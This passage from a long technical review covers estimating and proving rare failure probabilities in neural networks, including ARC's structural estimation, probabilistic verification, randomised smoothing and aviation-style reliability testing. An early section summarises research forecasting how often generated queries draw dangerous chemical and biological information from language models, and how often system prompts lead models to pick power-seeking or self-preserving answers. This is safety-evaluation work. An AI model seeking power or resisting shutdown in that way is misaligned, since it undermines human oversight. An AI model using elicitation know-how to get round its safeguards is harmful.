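ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Setting the share to 1/n gives a score of −(ln n + b)/a, which about one query in n will exceed. This score rises with n because the slope a is negative.

Suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above 10^-6, and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 10^-4. The exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.5, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The best query in 10,000 should therefore have a probability of about 10^-2.7 (0.2%), and the best in 100,000 about 10^-1.8 (1.7%).

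The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, whose upper tail gives a straight line on this scale. They chose it by analogy with the way language models improve predictably with more training, so the main support for this choice is how well the forecasts work.

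They tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. For most tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because a model can report this without repeated sampling. The baseline for comparison fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

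| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means the forecast is off by a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. So the method usually gives the right order of magnitude, but some of its errors can be very large. It underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

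In a smaller test that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues took up to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the most effective query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

They also tried the method on system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to see how often one would lead the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Its estimates of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made such an answer more likely than not, the average error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

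The method mainly assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Attackers can violate this assumption by adapting their queries to the model, and Jones and colleagues did not study how accurate the forecasts would be in that case. A line fitted to only ten points is also unstable, and the true tail may begin at queries too rare to appear in a small test. The longest forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, while commercial models receive billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but checking this would be expensive.

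An alternative is to search directly for a prompt that causes the behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that this search can find prompts too unusual to occur in practice and miss the ones that do occur.

### Estimating from the network's structure

ARC has since moved from language models to simpler networks and a more theoretical question, according to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*. ARC aims to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output from the network's structure, then train the network to reduce that probability (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). A separate system would judge which outputs are catastrophic.

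ARC gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of 10^-6. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is

10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18

Observing such an output directly would take about 10^18 draws, whereas about three million are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities. Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10^-6, a trillion times the estimate, so the analyst needs a good reason from the network's structure to assume independence.

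ARC imagines these reasons written as an explanation in a formal language, which an algorithm would use to compute the estimate. The explanation could be as long as the network's list of parameters and just as unreadable. ARC does not expect people to understand it, whereas most interpretability research aims for explanations that a person can follow.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture about how well this can work. Let M be a network with parameters θ whose output depends on a context c and a random input x. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π of at most roughly the same length as θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

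- G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run M on 1/ε² inputs.
- Averaged over random contexts, its squared error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
- G is "mechanistic".

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs, so G must be at least as accurate as sampling in about the same time. Using a large number of contexts prevents the explanation from simply stating the answers, because it is too short to list them all.

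ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator must deduce its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a simple analysis of a system with n input bits suggests an average output of 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because the structural analysis gives no reason to expect the untested inputs to behave like the tested ones.

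Even if the principle is true, it guarantees no better accuracy than sampling for rare events. When M outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the variance is about p, so the inequality allows a relative error of ε/√p. With N = 1/ε², this equals 1/√(Np), the relative error of plain sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, which have a lot of structure to exploit. It must also be possible to find the explanation, so ARC proposes a second version of the principle, in which an algorithm builds the explanation alongside training, using a comparable amount of compute.

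### Wide networks with random weights

In 2025 ARC had a proof sketch for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) gave the full result in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which shows how to estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are ordinary fully connected networks. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the method calculates how each layer transforms that distribution.

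The small network's average output can be calculated from the input distribution. If x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables, x1 − x2 is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The average of ReLU(x1 − x2) is then 1/√π, or about 0.564, and the other unit has the same average by symmetry, so the average output is 2/√π ≈ 1.128. The same distribution implies that claim B fails for about 0.006% of such inputs. Estimating that figure accurately by sampling would take millions of draws.

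With one hidden layer, the average can be calculated exactly. In deeper networks, values are no longer normally distributed after passing through a ReLU, so the method, called cumulant propagation, has to approximate. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many small contributions, which keeps the distributions close to normal. The method can therefore track cumulants up to some order and ignore the rest.

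Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that for networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, and for small enough tolerances, the method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU. For networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the computation sampling needed for the same error.

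The rare-event test was to estimate how often an output of such a network would exceed a high threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, the method's relative error was below 30% for probabilities of roughly two in a million. Plain sampling would need about six million runs to match that. The method was more accurate than all the alternatives until the probabilities fell to roughly two in 100 million. Below that, it did no better than an estimate of zero.

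The advantage shrinks with depth, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the current software often runs slower than sampling because its developers have not optimised it. ARC has since launched a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

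The proof bounds the method's average error over random choices of weights, but the estimate for any one network has no guaranteed error bound. Interval propagation does give sound bounds for individual networks.

The method's largest gap is that it does not yet work for trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make specific high-order cumulants important, and the method ignores these cumulants. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because its weights were no longer random.

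ARC hopes to give the estimator advice about which cumulants to track and to update this advice at each training step. One idea is to find a compressed description of the weights and treat the rest as random, but ARC doubts this works in its current form. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the wider research programme "an ambitious bet".

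## Can a statement about probability be proved rather than estimated?

No grid of squares can settle claim A, that the small network's output is positive, because some squares always contain a point of the diagonal, but a grid can still prove that exceptions are rare. Any exception must lie in a square that interval propagation left undecided, so under uniform draws the probability of failure is at most the total area of those squares. This bound is 2.98% on a 100 × 100 grid and 0.2998% on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid. Finer grids bring it as close to zero as one likes, so an exception of measure zero doesn't prevent a proof that failure is rare. A sample of 1,000 draws with no failures gives a similar bound, 0.3%, but only at 95% confidence, while the grid's bound needs no confidence level because it doesn't depend on random draws.

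### Adding up the boxes

Each box is either good (the claim provably holds throughout), bad (it provably fails throughout) or undecided. The probability of failure then satisfies

P(bad boxes) ≤ P(failure) ≤ P(bad boxes) + P(undecided boxes)

On the 1,000 × 1,000 grid, interval propagation leaves the same squares undecided for claim B, that the output is at least 0.0001, as for claim A. With squares of side 0.00001, however, it proves that claim B fails throughout the squares nearest the diagonal, which cover 0.017% of the unit square, and leaves another 0.004% undecided. Claim B's failure probability is therefore between 0.017% and 0.021% (the true value is about 0.02%), while claim A's is at most 0.003%.

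A program can start from the whole unit square and cut only the undecided squares into quarters. It then reaches the resolution of a 1,024 × 1,024 grid after examining about 12,000 squares instead of a million. If the distribution isn't uniform, the program adds up the squares' probabilities rather than their areas.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, turn this into a practical method. Their program always works on the undecided boxes with the largest probability, because deciding those narrows the bounds most. It computes linear bounds on the network's output for many boxes in parallel, updates the two totals and splits the boxes that are still undecided. The user can stop it at any time and keep the current bounds.

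The method also handles questions that combine several probabilities. A common fairness test requires the approval rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 0.8 times the rate for an advantaged group. If the program has bounded the rates at 40–44% and 50–52% respectively, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.88, so the network could pass or fail. Once the bounds narrow to 42–43% and 50–51%, the ratio must be at least 0.82 and the network passes.

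Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds on each probability converge to the true value if the output lies exactly on the claim's threshold with probability zero. Claim A meets this condition under uniform draws. The claim that the output is not negative fails it for a network that computes x1 in two separate units and subtracts one from the other, because the output is 0 everywhere. On a box of width h, plain intervals give an output between −h and h, so this claim is true but stays undecided on every box, however small. Lowering the threshold to −0.001 solves the problem, because the program can then prove the claim everywhere with boxes of width 0.001.

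### How large a network these proofs can handle

Much of the evidence comes from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between crewless aircraft. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. One safety property says that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score (the system chooses the lowest). Boetius and colleagues bounded the share of inputs that violate this property in three of the networks:

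| Result | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact share | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact share | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

The exact figures come from an earlier program running on faster hardware.

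The number of inputs limits the method more than the number of units. Boetius and colleagues used census data to check whether networks that predict high incomes treat men and women alike. With ten hidden units, the proof took less than half an hour for seven personal characteristics and more than an hour for eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations. With four inputs, enlarging the network to 10,000 units made little difference to the proof time, though the larger networks were no better at the task and may have learned equally simple rules.

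These proofs apply to the stated input distribution. In the income test, that distribution is a statistical model fitted to census records, so the proof does not establish whether the model describes real people correctly. Boetius and colleagues also do not account for rounding errors.

Images have too many inputs for this kind of splitting, so Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on whether each ReLU unit is on or off. They tested whether networks keep their label with at least 95% probability when normally distributed noise changes an image. For a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 1,024 units, their method settled 93% of cases within two minutes, compared with 10% for the method of Boetius and colleagues. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, the older method settled more cases, 92% compared with 48%.

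Splitting on units produces pieces that are not boxes, however, and their probabilities are hard to calculate. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound if those probabilities are exact, but in their experiments they estimated them by sampling, with confidence nearly always above 99.99%. This removes most of the reason to use the method, because 180 runs of the network on noisy copies of the image establish the same 95% bound at the same confidence, provided failures are rare enough that none appears in those runs.

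### Counting violations and mapping safe regions

If two networks both violate a safety property, an ordinary verifier cannot show which is worse. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts the violating inputs, treating the input space as a very fine grid. A solver checks whether each box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If it contains both, the program cuts the box in half and repeats both checks.

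Exact counting has been proved #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. It took more than three hours for networks with just two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. With five inputs, the program had not finished after 24 hours.

Their faster alternative, CountingProVe, throws away most of the input space at random:

1. Find some violations by sampling, and cut the box at their median along one input.
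2. Keep one of the two parts, chosen by a coin toss.
3. Repeat until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count.
4. After s cuts, multiply the count by 2^s, then by 2^(−β) as a safety margin.

Each violation survives s coin tosses with probability 2^(−s), so multiplying the number of surviving violations by 2^s gives the true total on average, wherever the cuts fall. The safety margin lowers this average to 2^(−β) times the true total. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches 2^β times its average with probability at most 2^(−β), so the chance that one run overestimates the total is also at most 2^(−β).

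Marzari and colleagues set β to 0.02, which allows a single run to overestimate up to 98.6% of the time. But they take the smallest result of 350 runs, which is too high only if all 350 are too high. The chance of that is at most 2^(−7), or 0.8%, so the smallest result is a lower bound with more than 99% confidence. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound.

For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took about four hours to put the share of violating inputs between 0.45% and 5.01%. The group later ran a million random inputs through the same network in 0.6 seconds and found violations in 0.75% of them. Even with the loose margin from Hoeffding's inequality, that sample puts the share below about 0.9% at 99% confidence. When violations are this common and a statistical guarantee is enough, plain sampling is much better.

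*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, which lists safe boxes in the input space. A random sample alone does not show which parts of that space are safe. ε-ProVe draws 3,500 inputs from a box, accepts the box if all of them are safe, rejects it if all are unsafe and otherwise cuts it in half. With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of each accepted box is unsafe. The sample from each box is this large because the guarantee covers up to 10,000 boxes at once. For the same ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to find 2,462 boxes that together cover 97.5% of the inputs in question.

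An accepted box can still contain violations. On the small network, 3,500 uniform draws miss claim B's band about half the time, and ε-ProVe would then accept the whole unit square. Its guarantee would still be correct, because the band covers far less than 0.5% of the square.

Proof can also be faster than estimation. For the three networks in the table, ε-ProVe took 20 to 65 seconds to produce upper bounds of 3.61%, 0.73% and 4.52%. For two of them, the program of Boetius and colleagues proved a tighter upper bound within 10 seconds.

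### Explanations that hold with probability τ

The same relaxation applies to explanations of single predictions. An abductive explanation fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. A probabilistic abductive explanation is a set E of features that fixes it with probability at least τ:

P(f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on E) ≥ τ

Here x is the input to be explained and z is a random input.

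Suppose the small network labels two inputs "close" when its output is at most 0.5, and we want to explain that label at (0.4, 0.6) under uniform draws:

| Features fixed | Probability of "close" |
|---|---|
| x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.6 | 100% |
| x1 = 0.4 | 90% |
| x2 = 0.6 | 90% |
| None | 75% |

With τ = 1 the explanation needs both features, with τ = 0.9 it needs one, and with τ = 0.75 it needs none. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) illustrate the benefit of a lower τ with a loan approval. An explanation that allows no exceptions might need six facts about the applicant, whereas income and debt-to-income ratio alone might give the same decision for 98% of matching applicants.

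Allowing exceptions makes minimal explanations harder to find. The deletion algorithm works for τ = 1 because fixing another feature can never make a guarantee fail, but with a lower τ it can. At (0.1, 0.2), where the label is again "close", the label stays the same with probability 60% if only x1 is fixed, 70% if only x2 is fixed, and 75% if neither is fixed. If τ is 0.75, the deletion algorithm starts with both features, cannot drop either one, and returns both, even though the empty set meets the threshold.

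Every efficient algorithm faces this difficulty. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a proof that finding a set from which nothing can be removed is NP-hard, even for decision trees with uniform inputs. For τ = 1, the same task takes only polynomial time on decision trees.

Finding the smallest set is even harder. For neural networks it is NP^PP-hard, which roughly means a search in which checking even one candidate requires counting. Koriche and colleagues list further negative results, including that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive constant. In the worst case, an efficient method could therefore return nearly every feature when a few would be enough.

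Explaining the whole model is easier. Bassan and colleagues average the probability above over random inputs x, and prove that this average never falls when another feature is fixed. For the labels "close" and "far apart", the average is 62.5% with no features fixed, 66.7% with one and 100% with both. The deletion approach therefore works again, and it takes polynomial time on decision trees with independent features. It also takes polynomial time on any model that itself runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, if the random inputs are the records in a fixed dataset.

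The guarantee assumes a fixed dataset, so it describes only the records in that dataset. Extending it to new inputs requires a statistical argument, as with any other sample. When τ = 1, there is exactly one minimal set for the whole model, containing every feature that ever makes a difference. With a lower τ, the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Koriche and colleagues explain a prediction with a weighted sum of at most k features, because a list of features doesn't show whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. The sum must equal the model's output at the input it explains. In their example, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation is that a short credit history adds 11 percentage points and a low debt ratio subtracts 3.

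Such an explanation is good if other inputs with the same weighted sum get similar outputs. Finding the best one by this standard is also NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues instead minimise the average squared gap between the weighted sum and the model's output. They draw inputs with probability proportional to e^(−σm), where m is the number of features that differ from the original, and prove that the error they care about is at most

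(1 + e^(−σ))^k

times the one they minimise. With five features, this factor is 32 for uniform draws (σ = 0), which makes the bound weak, but about 1.3 for σ = 3. An exact solver can find the best explanation for a given sample, but the step from the sample to the distribution holds only with high probability.

Many methods for explaining a black-box model mix exact and statistical steps in this way. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues let users write logical rules to exclude impossible inputs, such as a married student. They then measure how often a simple explanation agrees with the model on the remaining inputs. An exact count is usually infeasible, so they estimate the share of inputs on which the two agree, to within a chosen relative error at a chosen confidence. They stop early if a quick test shows that this share is too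 low for the explanation to be useful.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing derives a universal claim from a sample by replacing a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which gives an input x the label that f most often assigns to noisy copies of x. Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, stress that the guarantee holds for any classifier because it depends on the noise, not on the structure of f.

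Suppose f gives the top label to a share p of the noisy copies of x, where the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. If x moves by a distance r, the noisy copies move with it. The label loses most if f's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the movement, and even then its share is still

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This stays above one half up to the distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which is where the formula for the guaranteed distance comes from.

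Sampling is needed only to show that p is large. With σ = 0.5, if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the label is safe within a distance of 1.23. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the distance grows only to 1.91. The confidence level describes the sample, but the claim covers every point in the ball, including points in sets of measure zero.

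This is possible because smoothing removes exceptions that have measure zero. Suppose f labels two sensor readings "equal" if the small network outputs exactly 0, and "different" otherwise. The claim that f always answers "different" fails on the diagonal. But noise moves any point off the diagonal with probability 1, so the smoothed classifier g answers "different" everywhere, even at (0.5, 0.5), where "equal" was the right answer. Proving the claim for g doesn't make it true of f, so anyone who certifies g has to deploy g as well. In practice, deploying g means running f many times for each prediction, with a small chance that the sample produces a different label from g's.

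The argument covers any yes/no output, including whether an explanation method marks a pixel as important. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani et al., 2025) applies smoothing to explanations in this way. If all 1,000 noisy copies agree on a pixel, dividing the allowed 0.1% chance of error among all 784 pixels of an image reduces the certified distance only from 1.23 to 1.11. But the certificate shows only that the map of important pixels is stable, so a method that always highlighted the top left corner would pass.

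Hong and Hong use a second network to choose how much noise to add to each pixel, and report stronger guarantees than with equal noise everywhere.

### Compact proofs

An explanation of a network's inner workings can also help to prove how well the network performs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on a model's average accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program called a verifier takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and computes a worst-case bound on accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the bound should still hold, but it should be weak.

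The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input and count the correct answers. This gives an exact result but a very long proof. For a model that picks the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, it would take nearly 17 million runs. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, and usually gives a looser bound because it uses a worst-case value for whatever it doesn't calculate.

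A correct explanation can make a proof shorter and its bound tighter. A proof using the grid of 10,000 squares shows that the small network's output is positive for at least 97.02% of inputs. Knowing that the two units together compute the distance between x1 and x2 allows a proof of 100% in a single line of algebra. A proof that uses an understanding of only the unit ReLU(x1 − x2), and assumes only that the other unit is never negative, is just as short but gives a bound of only 50%. The bound therefore measures how much of the behaviour the explanation captures.

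Gross and colleagues tested this on transformers with a single attention layer, trained to output the largest number in a list. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the bound can measure how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the method for scoring explanations of this kind, regardless of how researchers found them, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

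The guarantee is about an average, so an input that the model gets wrong lowers the figure only slightly, whereas a single bad point would disqualify a circuit from the kind of proof that Hadad and colleagues give.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for the weights perfectly, and a proof has to assume that the unexplained remainders all push the output in the worst direction. These allowances compound through the calculation and may leave the bound too weak to be useful. The researchers also could not much shorten the part of the proof that covers what the attention layer copies to the output, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs. They suggest that larger models may require replacing the worst-case assumption with a heuristic about typical errors. With such a heuristic, which ARC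 uses in its structural estimates, the result would no longer be a proof.

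## How far can a statistical tendency be trusted?

Whether an explanation is true of a system is a separate question from whether a person can rely on it for a decision. Claim B, that the small network's output is at least 0.0001, is false for some inputs, but someone whose inputs really are uniform over the unit square can rely on it 99.98% of the time. Conversely, "the car brakes whenever its camera software detects a person" is always true of a car whose software never detects anyone, but a pedestrian can't rely on that car to brake.

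### Average costs and worst cases

A tendency is enough for decisions that depend on averages. If a system fails on at most 0.3% of inputs, and no failure costs more than $50, failures cost at most 15 cents per use on average. The owner can compare that with what the system earns per use.

This calculation depends on the cap on the cost. Suppose a system works on 99.9% of inputs and fails only on the one in a thousand where a failure costs $10,000. The average cost is then $10 per use, which can't be calculated from the success rate alone. Similarly, a loan model that is right about 99% of applicants could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up the other 1%.

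A tendency also gives no protection against the worst case, or against someone who picks inputs to cause a failure. It holds only for the distribution on which the analyst measured it.

### One in a million, a billion times a day

Suppose a system fails with probability 10^-6 per use, and people use it a billion times a day. The average number of failures is

10^-6 × 10^9 = 1,000 per day

A person who uses the system ten times a day has only about a 0.4% chance of meeting a failure in a year, so they can reasonably say that it practically always works. At the same failure rate, the company that runs the system has to plan for 1,000 failures every day.

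To get down to one failure a day, the company would need a failure probability of 10^-9. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion draws without a failure, which is as many inputs as the system handles in three days of ordinary use.

Requirements this strict are normal in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider the requirement excessive, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

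### Why testing cannot show such low failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that fails with probability 10^-9 during a ten-hour flight, or about 10^-10 per hour. The middle column below gives the average wait for its first failure. One failure is a very poor basis for estimating a rate, so a proper test would take even longer. The last column applies the 3/n rule to the more lenient target of 10^-9 per hour.

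| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure at 10^-10 per hour | Time without failures to show 10^-9 per hour, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 342,000 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | 34,200 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 34 years |

Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Engineers can fit a curve to the failure rate as they remove bugs and extrapolate it to the target. Butler and Finelli did this for an experimental program and found that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the system less.

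Another idea is to have separate teams each write a version of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each failed on one input in 100,000, and did so independently, they would fail together on one in ten billion. But in the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, the improvement was much smaller than independence would give, partly because inputs that are hard for one team's program tend to be hard for the others too. Learned systems trained on similar data probably share weaknesses in the same way.

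Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in terms of belief. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t0 hours without failing, they derive

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t0 / (t0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. To be confident of much more than the test has covered, an observer must have had good reasons for confidence before the test began.

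These limits are less severe for a system that can run much faster in a test than in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that acts once an hour would need about 32 years of testing to reach their target, and one that acts once a month would need 16 days. They doubted that real-time systems could benefit, but many learned systems can. Wu and Hilton, for example, ran small language models billions of times.

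In a follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation matches reality and whether the program that checks the answers can recognise a failure. They also argue that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available for it, and deny that their earlier paper set a fixed numerical limit.

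### Can earlier evidence make up the difference?

Most later replies try to use the observer's earlier reasons for confidence. A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one in that much detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor gives only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10^-3", and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that fits it.

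Take an assessor who is 90% confident that a program has no faults at all, and who wants to be 95% confident that it fails on at most one use in a billion. The most pessimistic prior puts the remaining 10% on a failure probability just above one in a billion, because such a program would be the hardest to tell apart from an acceptable one. After n clean runs, the assessor's confidence is at least

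0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 10^-9)^n)

The assessor's confidence reaches 95% after about 750 million runs, compared with three billion without the prior belief. If the assessor had started at 94.9%, about 21 million runs would have been enough. Earlier evidence therefore saves a great deal of testing only when it has already brought the assessor very close to 95%.

There is less of this evidence for learned systems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a simple protection program might be free of faults, but that nobody can expect this of driving software built on machine learning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) agrees that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible level. However, it says that carrying over evidence from earlier versions of a learned component is probably infeasible,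 because the models are not explainable enough. If so, a reliable explanation of what changed between two versions could save a lot of testing.

Another reply is to spread the risk over time through "confidence bootstrapping", which Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. A company begins with a limited deployment and expands it as its record of safe operation grows. This keeps the early risk small, but real users still bear it.

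Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious use of a failure log can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions if the log does not distinguish between types of failure. Their example is a monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that four failures occurred in 50,000 decisions, the assessor does not know how many were missed dangers.

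*CUBICS* (2026) still calls counting miles an impractical way to show that catastrophic failures are rare, and instead estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

### What safety standards ask for

Safety standards mostly do not require a demonstrated failure rate for software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the aviation software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. Littlewood and Strigini criticised its predecessor, DO-178B, for requiring a very low failure probability but accepting other evidence that could not establish it. Some people have since used their argument to defend the standard, on the grounds that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of 10^-9.

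IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its strictest safety level, though it also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Its lowest level for systems in continuous operation allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Showing even that with 99% confidence takes about 460,000 hours without a failure, or 53 years for a single copy. The standard also lists recommended development practices for each level. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users still did not agree on what following those practices shows about a finished system.

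Road vehicles have several overlapping standards, which Salako and Muhammad summarise:

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Extends both to components based on AI |
| UL 4600 | How to scrutinise the evidence behind a safety claim for an autonomous vehicle |

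ISO 21448 is particularly relevant to learned systems, because a network that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that existing standards and guidelines give only high-level principles and leave concrete methods to interpretation. Developers therefore have considerable freedom in how they combine proofs and statistics.

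### What readers understand by "usually"

Even a correct tendency can mislead if the reader attaches the wrong number to it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected ratings of uncertainty words from older psychological studies. The average rating for "usually" was 77%, based on 187 people. In Fanoos, Bayani and Mitsch use "usually" for a condition that was true of at least one sampled point, while an anchor has to reach 95%. Neither standard is close to what the average reader would expect.

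People's interpretations also vary widely around the average. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, asked 881 Dutch speakers to put percentages on 29 phrases. The answers for "almost always" ranged from 70% to 100%, and those for "probable" from 40% to 95%. The 226 participants who were statisticians or did statistical analyses regularly agreed with one another no more than the other participants did.

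Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, were more optimistic. They compared 20 studies and found that the average probability people assigned to most expressions varied only modestly from study to study, so they thought a standard list of meanings might be useful. The two findings are compatible, because averages can be stable while individuals disagree. The disagreement matters more here, because a safety decision depends on how one particular engineer or passenger interprets the word.

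Words for small probabilities cause even more trouble. In the studies reviewed in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. Claim B fails on 0.02% of uniform draws, so a reader told that its failures are "rare" might imagine them 500 times as common as they are. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, 45% of participants described a risk of 1 in 200 as "common", a word that is officially used in the EU only for larger risks. Patients who use the word this way may instead underestimate a risk that a leaflet calls common.

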